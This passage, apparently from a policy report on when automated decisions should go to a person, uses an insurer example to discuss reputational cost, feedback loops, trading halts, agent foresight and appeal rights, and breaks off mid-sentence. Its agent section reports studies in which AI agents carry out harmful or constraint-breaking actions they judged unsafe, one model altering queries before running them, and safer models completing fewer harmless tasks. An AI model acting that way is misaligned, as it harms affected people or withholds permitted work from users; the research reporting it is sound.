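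The loss may also depend on how surprised people are. Jiang and colleagues (2026, cited in Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, *Whose Risks Count?*, 2026) found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had disclosed the risk beforehand. Disclosure may have reduced the reaction, or the companies that disclose may differ in other ways.

All these studies estimate R, the loss once a scandal has happened. They don't estimate s, because they start from cases that became public and don't count the errors that never did. They also don't help organisations without shares, such as local councils or mutual insurers, which would have to look at cancelled policies, complaints or difficulty recruiting staff.

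### Whether people blame software less

Investors are guessing how customers will react. Two sets of experiments tested people's reactions more directly, and their results seem at first to conflict.

*When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) reports eight experiments on errors that harmed a company's customers. People reacted less negatively to the brand when an algorithm had made the error than when a person had. The researchers suggest that people hold an algorithm less responsible because they see it as less able to form intentions and make choices. People were harsher when the algorithm had human characteristics, learned from data, did a subjective task or dealt with customers interactively.

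*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) examined AI failures in public services, such as the allocation of benefits. In 13 experiments with 3,724 participants, people who learned that one AI system had failed readily expected another to fail. They generalized less from one human official's failure to another official, apparently because they see AI systems as more alike than people are.

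Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi measured how much people blame the brand responsible for an error, while Longoni and colleagues measured how far people extend their distrust to unrelated systems, so both results can be true. If an insurer wrongly refuses a claim for a burst pipe, householders may forgive it sooner if software made the mistake than if a clerk did. But customers with car and travel policies may begin to doubt the software that handles their claims, even if it is a separate system that works well. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi also studied companies, whereas Longoni and colleagues studied government, and people who can't take their business elsewhere may judge errors differently.

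For the insurer, this means low blame per error is weak evidence of a low R. An insurer with one product might benefit from people's leniency, but one that sells ten products under the same name and describes them all as "AI-powered" has more to lose from a single failure. Its competitors will also suffer part of the damage, which the insurer has no financial reason to count.

The results also complicate the case for review. If customers judge human errors more harshly, a wrong refusal confirmed by a reviewer may do more damage than one nobody reviewed. The table assumes that both do the same damage.

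### Air Canada, ANZ and Commonwealth Bank

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. In February 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. News organisations around the world reported the case.

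The criterion would have helped somewhat here. The airline could not have justified checking every chatbot answer, but it could have cheaply passed questions about bereavement fares to an employee, because there are few of them. A wrong answer to one could damage the airline's reputation, since the people asking attract sympathy and the story is easy to understand. The chatbot was also humanlike and interactive, two of the features that made people less forgiving in Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi's experiments.

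Human review alone would not have been enough, however. Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and an employee admitted the wording was misleading, but the airline still did not pay. It then publicly contested a claim worth a few hundred dollars. A reviewer who checks only whether the policy allows a refund will miss the risk to the airline's reputation, which was the reason to review the case.

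Fast Company's *Why some decisions need a human in the room* recounts how some employees of ANZ, an Australian bank, learned in August 2025 that they were losing their jobs when they received an automated email with instructions for returning their laptops. No manager had spoken to them yet. ANZ apologised, blamed a scheduling error and offered counselling. The president of the Finance Sector Union called it "a disgusting way for workers to learn about job cuts."

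As the article points out, the decision to cut the jobs may have been sound, and the damage came from the way the staff found out. The formula leaves out this kind of damage because W counts only wrong decisions. A correct decision can also cause a scandal if people think that a person should have made it, or at least delivered it. For dismissals, account closures and refusals after a death, the insurer should therefore count every decision in the class and estimate s accordingly. ANZ must have saved very little by sending the emails without a check, and holding each one until a manager confirmed that the conversation had taken place would have cost almost nothing. The saving was so small compared with the damage that ANZ would not have needed an accurate estimate of R to justify the check.

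Australia's Commonwealth Bank announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union disputed this, saying call volumes were rising and the bank was offering staff overtime. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologised, and admitted it had not properly considered whether it still needed the jobs.

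Managers decided on those cuts, so the case is not an example of an automated decision that a person should have stopped, but it does warn that the efficiency gain can be misjudged too. Commonwealth Bank's saving was a forecast, and it was wrong, though organisations tend to treat the efficiency gain as known and the reputational cost as speculation. If the insurer's £2 million figure leaves out the extra calls from confused customers, the insurer will automate too much even with a perfect estimate of reputational cost.

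None of the three companies has published an estimate of what the publicity cost it. The cases show how a scandal starts and where a hold might have prevented it, but not whether the reputational cost was greater than the saving.

### Harm that costs the organisation nothing

The most serious objection to the criterion is that it protects the organisation instead of the people it harms. Armour and colleagues' results support this. In the 14 cases where misconduct hurt people who did not trade with the company, for example through failures to guard against money laundering, the share price did not fall significantly, and on average it rose slightly. The fines in those cases were larger, on average, than fines for harming customers or investors.

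An insurer also deals with people who are not its customers. If the burst pipe floods the flat downstairs, the neighbour may claim against the householder's policy. The neighbour didn't choose this insurer and can't threaten to leave it, so the insurer has less to lose by wrongly refusing the neighbour's claim, even though this may do as much harm as wrongly refusing the householder's.

Allmendinger and colleagues found a similar pattern in what companies disclose about AI. For 1,901 AI incidents, they checked whether the companies involved had mentioned that type of risk in their filings to the US securities regulator, either beforehand or in their next filing. Companies had done so for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Even when companies disclosed a risk, they often named only themselves as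 harmed, as they did in 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents involving the safety and failures of AI systems.

The researchers conclude that companies tend to disclose a harm in their filings when someone can make them pay for it. This is reasonable, but they observed disclosures and not costs, so some of the undisclosed harms may have been expensive. The pattern can also change quickly. Before 2024, companies failed to disclose the risk behind 85% of incidents in which AI systems demeaned or discriminated against social groups. Since then, the figure has been 3%.

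One remedy is to make such harms more expensive for the company. A VoxEU column on the British study argues that regulators should impose much larger penalties where the victims are third parties, since the market won't punish the company for harming them. Allmendinger and colleagues also favour fines for harms that currently cost companies little. Fines aren't a reputational cost, but they raise the cost of an error in the ordinary threshold rule, which can send more decisions to a person.

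The objection is right that the criterion gives an organisation a selfish reason to review some decisions. This is useful because managers act on selfish reasons without a regulator watching. The criterion becomes dangerous only if the organisation automates a decision because the reputational cost is low, without also applying the criterion on explanation and appeal.

### Deciding with rough figures

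Critics can also say that s and R are guesses, and that multiplying them by a number of errors gives a false impression of precision. Caetano and colleagues warn that methods for quantifying AI risk are immature and error-prone. They add that organisations have incentives to underestimate a risk whenever they have discretion. The manager who proposed the automation will usually find it easy to believe that a scandal is unlikely.

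The insurer can still choose between the policies in the table without exact figures if it knows how wrong its estimates would have to be to change the choice. With a £10 million loss, full automation breaks even against its £2 million saving when each error has about a 1 in 4,500 chance of causing a scandal. The original estimate was 1 in 2,000, so the verdict on the class as a whole would reverse if that estimate were too high by a little more than a factor of two. The insurer should therefore not be confident in that verdict.

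The conclusion about the exposed tenth of claims is much more robust. Reviewing them costs £200,000, and even if reviewers catch only half the errors, the review pays for itself unless the chance of a scandal is below about 1 in 19,000. The insurer could have overestimated that chance by a factor of nine and still be right to review them. This assumes it has identified the exposed claims correctly, which requires judging what upsets people and can't be done from past share prices.

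Ten years without a scandal would not prove that the insurer was right to automate everything. Suppose the software made 10,000 errors in that time. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the insurer could be 95% confident only that the chance of an error causing a scandal is below 3 in 10,000, or about 1 in 3,300. At that rate, the expected reputational cost would be £2.6 million a year, still more than automation saves. The clean record would, however, make a chance as high as 1 in 2,000 look doubtful.

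Countering the incentive to underestimate takes organisational rules more than better mathematics. Whoever estimates s and R should not have a budget that depends on the saving. The insurer should also write down the estimates before automating, so that it can later compare them with the complaints that reached a newspaper, an ombudsman or a member of parliament. Such near misses are far more common than scandals, so the insurer has something to count.

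### Reputation as a pretext

An organisation can also use reputation as an excuse for a decision it wants to make for other reasons. American bank supervisors used to consider "reputation risk", the danger that bad publicity would harm a bank, alongside risks such as unpaid loans. Critics argued that this let officials press banks to drop lawful but unpopular customers without having to show any financial danger.

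In March 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced that it would stop examining banks for reputation risk. The Federal Reserve followed in June. In October the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, proposed a rule that would forbid them to criticise or penalise a bank for reputation risk, or to press it to close accounts because of a customer's political or religious views or lawful but politically disfavoured business. The agencies argued that reputation risk was too subjective to measure and that examiners could not reliably predict it.

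Their argument also applies to the criterion to some extent, because the insurer's estimate of s is just as subjective. But the proposal restricts what supervisors may do to banks, not how a bank protects its own reputation, and the Federal Reserve said that its change was not meant to affect how banks use the concept in their own risk management.

In the dispute over bank supervision, reputation was a reason to end the relationship with a customer. Under the criterion, it is only a reason to have a person review the case, and the reviewer should then decide it on the same policy terms as any other. If a bank's software proposes to close the account of a controversial but lawful business, the risk of publicity justifies holding the closure for review, but a reviewer who gives "reputation" as the reason for closing the account has misused the rule.

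The choice of which cases to hold can also be unfair. An insurer that wanted only to avoid bad publicity would hold claims from journalists, celebrities and people with many followers online, and leave everyone else's to the software. Applying the formula mechanically would have the same result, since s is higher for a customer with a newspaper column. The insurer should therefore define its exposed classes by the type of decision, such as refusals that allege fraud, and exclude the claimant's prominence from the trigger. This will be slightly less efficient, because the insurer will review some claims that nobody would have written about.

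## Downstream effects that cannot be simulated

An insurer's records of past claims are a poor guide to a decision that changes how other people behave, because the insurer collected them before those people reacted.

Simulating a decision means working out its consequences before it takes effect, either by running it on a copy of the system or by using a model that has correctly predicted similar consequences. If the insurer can do neither, the criterion on downstream effects requires a person to decide.

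### Four kinds of unmodelled effect

People speak of "unforeseen consequences" when they mean any of four problems, and each needs a different remedy.

The low-confidence trigger deals with uncertainty about the case, such as whether a pipe burst suddenly or leaked for months. A case unlike the training data, such as a claim for an unfamiliar heating system, calls for the separate novelty check.

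Sometimes the organisation knows about an effect but has left it out of the model. Suppose every refusal for "gradual damage" adds a note to a database that other insurers consult when they set prices. Somebody at the insurer knows this, but the model covers nothing after the refusal letter. The insurer can add the effect to the model or test the refusal on a copy of the database, and should hold such refusals until it has done one or the other.

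The hardest problem is that repairers, customers and rival insurers notice what the software does and adjust, which changes the situation. More records from before the change won't help. This is the main reason for having a separate criterion.

### Predictions that change the outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when acting on it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

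They work through the mathematics with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to loans. Suppose that, at the ordinary interest rate, 70% of a bank's riskier borrowers and 30% of its safer borrowers would miss a payment. The bank raises the rate for anyone whose predicted risk is above 50% and lowers it for anyone below. Each percentage point of predicted risk above 50% adds a fifth of a point to the real risk, and each point below 50% subtracts the same amount.

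The bank's first model predicts that 70% of the riskier group will miss a payment. That is 20 points above 50%, so the higher interest rate adds four points and 74% miss a payment. The bank retrains the model on the new records, and it now predicts 74%. The bank raises the rate again, and 74.8% miss a payment. After a few more rounds, the prediction and the outcome meet at 75%.

Perdomo and colleagues call this model performatively stable, because retraining no longer changes it. It is also perfectly calibrated, since it predicts that 75% will miss a payment and 75% do. But the bank's own pricing caused five of those 75 percentage points, and comparing predictions with outcomes would not reveal this. Good accuracy is therefore not evidence that a decision is harmless. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves more generally that a predictor can shape outcomes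 while its predictions remain practically indistinguishable from the truth.

A stable model can be less accurate than an unstable one. In the loan example, the bank would get the lowest average squared error by predicting 83% for the riskier group, although only about 77% would then miss a payment. This overestimate would reduce the error by making the riskier borrowers worse off. It would push the two groups' rates of missed payments further apart, and outcomes are easier to predict in groups with extreme rates.

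Repeated retraining doesn't always produce a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does when the measure of error is well behaved and a small change in the model has only a limited effect on people's behaviour. If each extra point of predicted risk added more than a point of real risk, every round of retraining would raise the prediction by more than the last. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the guarantee of stability to cases where people respond in arbitrary ways. Stability prevents a runaway loop, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which retraining converges on the model with the largest error.

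### Repairers who learn the wording

Nobody tried to influence the model in the bank's case, but people often do. Researchers call this strategic classification, and Perdomo and colleagues treat it as a special case of performative prediction. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), most models of strategic behaviour start from what each person stands to gain, whereas performative prediction assumes only that behaviour changes smoothly.

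The plumbers who repair customers' leaks also have something to gain from the insurer's decisions. Suppose 1,000 customers report leaks. The policy covers the 700 that were sudden and excludes the 300 that were gradual. The software has learned to pay when the plumber's invoice contains the words "sudden failure". At first, plumbers use the phrase for 665 of the sudden leaks and 15 of the gradual ones. The insurer pays 680 claims, 15 of them wrongly, so a confidence of 98% is accurate.

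Then repairers share what they have learned. They begin to write "sudden failure" on 200 of the gradual leaks, some dishonestly and others because the cause was debatable. The insurer now pays 865 claims, 200 of them (23%) wrongly. The software's confidence is still 98% because it is based on the old invoices, so all these claims pass the 95% threshold. At £400 an error, the expected cost is £92 a claim, compared with £20 for a review.

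The insurer still refuses claims from 35 customers with sudden leaks because their plumbers used different wording. Customers soon learn which plumbers get claims paid, and a plumber who writes a precise description, such as "corroded joint, failed on Tuesday", loses work as a result.

A reviewer looking at one of these claims would probably see nothing wrong. The change is visible only across many claims, where the share of invoices containing the phrase has risen from 68% to 87%. Human review was therefore more important for the decision to start paying based on a two-word phrase than for any single payment. To catch responses of this kind, the insurer should require human review when it changes its rules and when what people submit shifts suddenly.

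### Feedback loops in predictive policing

A system can also give misleading results when it learns only from data gathered in places it selected. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed software that uses crime records to decide where to send police patrols. Police find crime where they patrol, the new records go back into the software, and the software sends more patrols to the same place.

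Their model has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn contains red balls for A and black balls for B, in proportion to the crime recorded so far. Each day works as follows:

1. The software draws a ball at random, and the officer goes to the area of that colour.
2. The ball goes back into the urn.
3. If the officer finds a crime, the software adds another ball of the same colour.

Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to area A and an 11% chance on a visit to area B. Ensign and colleagues aim to divide patrols in proportion to crime, which would send the officer to B on about 52% of days.

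If the urn starts with equal numbers, the officer goes to each area half the time, and about 52% of new balls are black, which is correct. But once 60% of the balls in the urn are black, the officer visits B more often, and 62% of new balls are black. When the urn is 90% black, nearly 91% of new balls are black. The percentage of black balls is always a little higher among new balls than in the urn, so the urn keeps filling with black. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the officer goes to B every day.

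The problem persists even when the areas have equal crime rates. The long-run split between them is then random, with probabilities that depend on the balls the urn started with, and the software never detects that the rates are equal.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with data from Oakland, California, that Lum and Isaac assembled for an earlier study. Based on estimated drug use, the area with the most recorded incidents should have received 56.7% of patrols when paired with the area with the second most, and 61.0% when paired with an area chosen at random. In both simulations it ended up with 100%. Adding crimes that residents reported, with equal weight, reduced the error but did not remove it.

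If the officer goes to B 90% of the time, the software can correct for this by discarding 90% of the crimes found there and only 10% of those found in A. In the urn, this means drawing a second ball and adding a new one only if the two colours differ. With this correction, the simulated patrols settled close to the right proportions. However, the proof assumes that officers find crime at its true rate and that residents report it evenly. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime reports are noisy and skewed, so the correction may fail.

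An insurer that sends fraud investigators to the postcodes where it found fraud last year creates the same feedback loop as the urn. It could limit the loop by also investigating a small random sample of claims from all postcodes. It needs to check a similar sample of refusals, because a wrongly refused customer who doesn't complain leaves no sign of an error.

### The value of waiting

Holding a decision can be worthwhile even when nobody can predict its effects. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, studied whether to develop wild land. They showed independently that a planner who simply averages the possible outcomes will choose the irreversible option too often, because the average leaves out the value of being able to decide later with better information.

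Suppose an action has a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of permanently losing 100. Acting now has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5. Waiting reduces the payoff by 1 but reveals which outcome would follow, so the organisation can act only if it would gain. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 1, or 8.5, which makes it the better choice even though acting now also has a positive expected value.

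If the organisation can undo the loss for 5, however, acting now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5, or 9.25, which is better than waiting. In this example, waiting is better only if undoing the loss costs more than 20.

The organisation can't know the exact chance of harm from an effect it is unable to simulate, but it doesn't need to. With a permanent loss of 100 and a waiting cost of 1, waiting is the better choice whenever the chance of harm is above 1%, provided that waiting reveals every bad case. If the chance of harm is 5%, waiting is still better as long as it reveals more than one in five of the bad cases.

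An organisation can reverse a harm only if it notices it. If half the harms in the example went unnoticed and became permanent, acting now would be worth about 6.9, and waiting would again be the better choice. Waiting is useful only if the organisation expects to learn something in the meantime. Holding a claim in a queue for a fortnight when nobody is going to look for new facts lowers the decision's value by 1 with no benefit.

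The insurer also has to consider how waiting harms the householder. A family with a flooded kitchen may suffer permanent damage from mould while the insurer gathers information. The insurer can separate the two decisions by paying for emergency drying at once, because that mistake would cost at most a few hundred pounds, and holding back any refusal of the full claim until it has that information.

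### Five observable tests

An organisation can't write a trigger for effects it hasn't thought of, but it can list features that make such effects more likely or more serious and that software or a clerk can check.

| Test | What to check | A decision the insurer should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Whether the organisation can undo the effects within a set time and cost | Telling the police that a customer committed fraud |
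| Reach | How many people outside the case will feel the effects | Refusing every burst-pipe claim from one cold week |
| Novelty | Whether the organisation has made such decisions before and followed up the results | The first refusals under a new policy exclusion |
| Links to other systems | Whether other software acts on the result before a person sees it | Adding a name to a fraud database that other insurers use |
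| Many copies acting alike | Whether the same software makes the same choice in many places at once | Applying an update that several insurers receive overnight |

Reversibility matters most, because most of the reason for waiting disappears if a decision can be undone cheaply and reliably. People need a definition of it that they would all apply in the same way, and *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) offers one for insuring AI agents. Under this definition, an action has side effects if it changes something outside the agent, such as a ledger, a legal commitment or a message to a third party, and the agent can't undo the change freely and immediately on its own, within the time and cost limits in a contract. An insurer could set these limits at, say, two working days and £50.

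The idea has a longer history in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes earlier work that penalised an agent for making states of the world unreachable, and other work that taught agents to recognise irreversible actions from the order in which events usually happen. Agents that operate ordinary software often don't distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) gives the example of an agent that treats a "Confirm Delete" button like a "Next" button, and so deletes files at the same level of confidence as it turns a page.

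A hundred claims handlers who read an ambiguous clause will disagree about it, so a customer who is refused can ask for someone else. But if five insurers use the same supplier's software, a customer refused by the first will probably get the same answer from the other four. None of the five can simulate this effect alone, because each sees only its own claims.

### What stock market trading halts show

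Stock exchanges have long experience of interrupting automated and human decisions together. American exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987. Under current rules, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. The 7% rule halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

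Trading restarts on schedule after these halts whether or not anybody has made a decision, so they are pauses rather than escalations. They give traders time to find out why prices are falling and to check that their own software is working correctly. The exchange only needs to measure how far the index has fallen, so nobody has to forecast the crash.

China's stock market circuit breaker failed within a week. Under a rule that took effect at the start of January 2016, a 5% fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both limits on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

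The two limits were probably too close together. After the 15-minute halt, a further fall of two points would have stopped every shareholder from selling until the next day, so anyone thinking of selling had a reason to do it at once. Economists call this the magnet effect, because prices seem to be drawn towards the limit.

The evidence for the effect is mixed. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) found that prices of Taiwanese shares accelerated as they neared the upper daily limit, but found only weak signs of this near the lower one. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a theoretical model in which a circuit breaker makes prices more volatile and a halt more likely. A working group of American exchanges and trading firms reviewed the halts of March 2020 and found no significant rush. China's experience doesn't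 settle the question, because prices there were already falling for other reasons. The gap between the limits may matter more than the halt itself.

People adjust their behaviour to a published trigger, as they do to any other rule. If repairers learn that a person reviews every claim over £10,000, some will submit invoices for £9,900. The insurer can reduce this by also reviewing a random share of claims just below the limit and watching for a cluster of claims there.

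### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital had no working stop for its trading software when it malfunctioned. The firm had left an old, unused function in the software that sent its orders to the market, and then installed new code incorrectly. According to the American securities regulator, the SEC, some orders set off the old function, and the software kept sending more because it could no longer recognise when it had filled an order.

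While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the software sent more than 4 million orders into the market in 45 minutes. Knight traded over 397 million shares. According to the SEC order, by the time the software stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in 74 others. It lost over $460 million closing these positions, or about $10 million for each minute the fault had run. *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) reported that the loss took the firm to the edge of bankruptcy.

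Before the market opened, Knight's system sent 97 automated emails that identified an error, according to *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a note by the law firm WilmerHale. Nobody acted on the emails, because they were not designed as alerts and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. Knight also had a risk-monitoring tool, but the firm had not connected it to the software that sent the orders, as Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains. Passing a capital limit therefore did not stop the orders, which kept going out while technicians looked for the fault.

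No single order would have met a trigger for high stakes or low confidence. A limit on the total, such as a hold once the firm's positions passed a set value, would have caught the fault early without Knight having to understand it first. Likewise, if the insurer's software refuses 300 claims in a morning when it normally refuses 40, the insurer should hold the rest and then look for the reason.

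### Whether AI agents foresee the effects of their actions

An organisation might try to avoid these problems by asking the AI agent to predict an action's consequences before taking it. Researchers tested this ability in several ways in 2025 and 2026, mostly on effects that were knowable in principle, which are easier to predict than the reactions of repairers or stock traders.

*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a copy of a company's IT system in which one change can automatically set off others. In one example, an agent assigns a piece of equipment to an employee. The employee now has more than three items, so a hidden rule lowers their security clearance by one level. Another rule then removes equipment that requires the higher clearance. The agent sees only a message that the assignment succeeded.

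Four leading models of late 2025 completed 22% to 38% of the tasks in this system, but only 2% to 8% without breaking a constraint. When the researchers showed them every change in the database after each action, they completed 14% to 30% without breaking a constraint. Models asked to predict the changes were less than 30% accurate. Newer models may well do better, but the improvement from seeing the database suggests that companies should give agents fuller feedback whatever model they use.

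*MongoBench* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower question of whether a model can predict which records a database query will match. This matters if the query decides which records to delete. Four models predicted the exact set 70.1% to 92.1% of the time. Three of them had also written the test queries, and they predicted the wrong set for 10% to 31% of their own.

Chen and colleagues then let the models run each query on the real database software. Three of the four scored between 99.7% and 100%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92.1%, because it sometimes altered the query before running it. An organisation that can run a harmless version of an action should do so first, and should check that it matches the action it means to carry out.

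Agents can also have all the facts and fail to combine them. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 600 office tasks in which the danger appeared only when the agent combined information from different screens. One task was to book a spa session for a client. The session page listed the water temperature as 40°C, but according to the client's record, she was pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C.

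General-purpose models from the DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi families took the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and whether it reasoned first. When the user stated the danger in one sentence, the range fell to 1.1% to 22.0%. So an organisation that already knows about an effect should state it in the instructions rather than expect the agent to work it out.

Missing knowledge was only part of the explanation. When Zhou and colleagues showed DeepSeek models the same pages and asked whether to proceed, the models, if allowed to reason, answered "stop" on 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks. When acting on those pages, they still carried out 18% to 51% of the harms. In another test, the researchers interrupted a DeepSeek model just before the final click to ask whether the action should go ahead, which reduced harmful confirmations by only 5 to 12 percentage points.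 An agent's own judgement of whether an action is safe, even when correct, is therefore too weak to serve as the trigger for passing the decision to a person.

The proprietary models were much safer. Claude Opus 5.5 never took the harmful action in the main test, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so in at most 3.6% of runs. But Opus 5.5 completed 78.4% of the harmless versions of the tasks and GPT-6.1 Sol, at its low reasoning setting, 83.6%, while the other general-purpose models completed over 90%. An insurer using one of these agents would make fewer harmful decisions but stall more claims.

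A more elaborate approach gives the agent a separate model that forecasts the consequences of each proposed action and blocks those that look harmful. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with four models in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. On office-style tasks, blocking raised the safety score of all four. On simulated household tasks, the share of tasks confirmed as completed safely rose for one model and fell for the other three. The approach also used about 6.3 times as much text processing on the office tasks, which makes every decision more expensive.

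Zhao and colleagues then checked whether the forecasts caused the gains. When they inverted the forecasts for the model Qwen3.5-27B, its safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1 out of 100, but its task completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done will look safe, so a high safety score alone doesn't show foresight. The forecasts also tended to miss more risks beyond the next step, where second-order effects appear.

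Giving agents an optional simulator may achieve little. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that many agents were reluctant to use one. Those that did often considered only one possible future or overrode the result with their own confident reasoning. An organisation that has a good simulator should run it automatically before the agent acts.

### Objections to the criterion

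Every decision has effects that nobody modelled, so a strict reading of the criterion would send everything to a person. A paid claim might lead a neighbour to buy a policy, and a refused one might end a friendship. The criterion therefore needs the five tests and a calculation of whether waiting is worthwhile. A hold is worthwhile only if the likely permanent loss exceeds the loss caused by the delay, and most single claims fall well short of that.

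The cost also falls if the insurer holds changes to its rules instead of individual claims. If it changes its claims software once a month and each two-week hold with proper checks costs £5,000, the holds cost £60,000 a year, against an efficiency gain of £2 million. They would still miss effects that build up slowly without a rule change, so the insurer also needs the checks on invoice wording and refusal rates.

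The other objection, that people can't simulate these effects either, is harder to answer. A reviewer with a file about a burst pipe can't predict what repairers will do next year any better than the software can. An opinion article on Mondaq, a website that publishes legal commentary, argues that the most advanced agents act too fast and interact with too many outside systems for a person to follow them. It recommends using software to monitor the agents and report to people, and moving gradually from simple internal uses to more consequential ones.

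Interruption can give the insurer time to learn more, even if the reviewer cannot foresee the effects of the decision. A week after the freeze, the insurer will know how many pipes burst, whether the regulator has said anything and what other insurers are doing. The software could use these facts too, but only if somebody has stopped it from sending the letters.

Stopping an automated decision can also allow time for a smaller trial. The insurer might apply its new rule on invoice wording in one region for three months before using it everywhere. The trial has to be large enough to give people a reason to respond. If the rule applied to 1% of claims scattered across the country, no repairer would bother to learn the wording, and the rule would wrongly appear safe. A region where local plumbers depend on the insurer for much of their work would be a better test.

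A person can look for information that isn't in any file. The manager responsible for the new rule could call a few repairers and ask how they decide what to write on an invoice. This would take an afternoon and would probably tell the manager more about how repairers would respond to the rule than another year of past claims.

Finally, a person has to be accountable for the choice. Even when the insurer can't know what will follow, it is choosing who bears the risk. A named manager can record what they expect to happen, what would change their mind and when they will check. If the share of invoices containing "sudden failure" then rises by 19 percentage points, that manager must withdraw the rule.

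## Decisions that leave people without an explanation or an appeal

Withdrawing a faulty rule helps future customers, but a householder it has already refused still needs a way to have that refusal changed. An address for complaints may not be enough.

### What a person needs to contest a decision

To contest a decision, a person needs notice of it, reasons specific enough to answer, a reviewer with the power to change the result, time to appeal before the harm is done, and a remedy. An organisation can remove any one of these and still have an appeals procedure.

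| What the householder needs | What would provide it | How it can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A letter stating that the insurer has reduced the payment, and by how much | The bank statement shows a smaller payment and nothing else |
| Specific reasons | "The plumber's report dates the start of the leak to March" | "Your claim does not meet the policy terms" |
| A reviewer with power | Someone who can reopen the file and order payment | A complaints team that can check only whether the software ran correctly |
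| Time | An answer while the kitchen can still be saved | A four-month wait, during which mould spreads |
| A remedy | Payment, and correction of every record the refusal created | Payment, but with a fraud marker left where other insurers can see it |

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer a hearing before they stop someone's welfare payments. The recipient must get notice with detailed reasons, a chance to argue in person and question witnesses, a lawyer if they want one, and an impartial decision-maker who gives reasons based only on the law and the evidence heard. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), a law professor's book chapter, proposes a shorter list for all but the most trivial or routine cases: a chance to explain one's case, a human decision-maker, an explanation and an appeal. This list leaves out time and a remedy, and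 without them a person can win an appeal but gain nothing from it.

The insurer can check all five before it automates a type of refusal. If the software can't produce a reason a customer could answer, a person should decide those claims and write the reason. If the reviewer can't write one either, perhaps because the only evidence is a high fraud score, the insurer has no defensible ground for refusal and should pay or investigate further.

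### Explanation, recourse and appeal

An explanation gives people the reasons a decision went against them. Recourse is a change they could make that would alter the decision. In an appeal, they ask the organisation to change the decision because they believe it was wrong.

Suppose the insurer's software declines to cover a house because its pipes are 50 years old. The age of the pipes is the explanation, and the owner's recourse is to replace them and apply again. But if the owner already replaced them in 2019 and the insurer's records are out of date, the owner needs an appeal, because recourse would mean replacing the pipes a second time.

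Recourse is most useful when people can apply again, as with loans, jobs and insurance cover. It does little for the householder with the flooded kitchen, who can't change how the pipe burst. Decisions about claims, fines and demands for repayment concern past events, so the people affected mostly need an appeal.

Even where recourse exists, following it may not make a person better qualified. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) criticises methods that treat the model as fixed and ignore whether the recommended changes improve people's true qualifications or only the decisions they receive. For example, if claims software rewards the phrase "sudden failure", customers advised to find a plumber who writes it would get their claims paid even when the leak was gradual.

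Good advice can also stop working when many people follow it. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) examines advice given to people competing for limited resources. If a lender has 100 loans and tells 60 rejected applicants how to reach the qualifying score of 70, all 60 may reach it, leaving 160 qualified applicants for 100 loans. The lender then has to raise the qualifying score, and some people who followed its advice are refused again. Jabbari proposes choosing both who receives advice and the score they are told to aim for. In experiments, individual targets made the advice more reliable, but following it took more effort.

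### Finding people with no recourse

Some people can do nothing that would change a model's answer. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, call this a fixed prediction and developed a procedure for detecting it, known as recourse verification:

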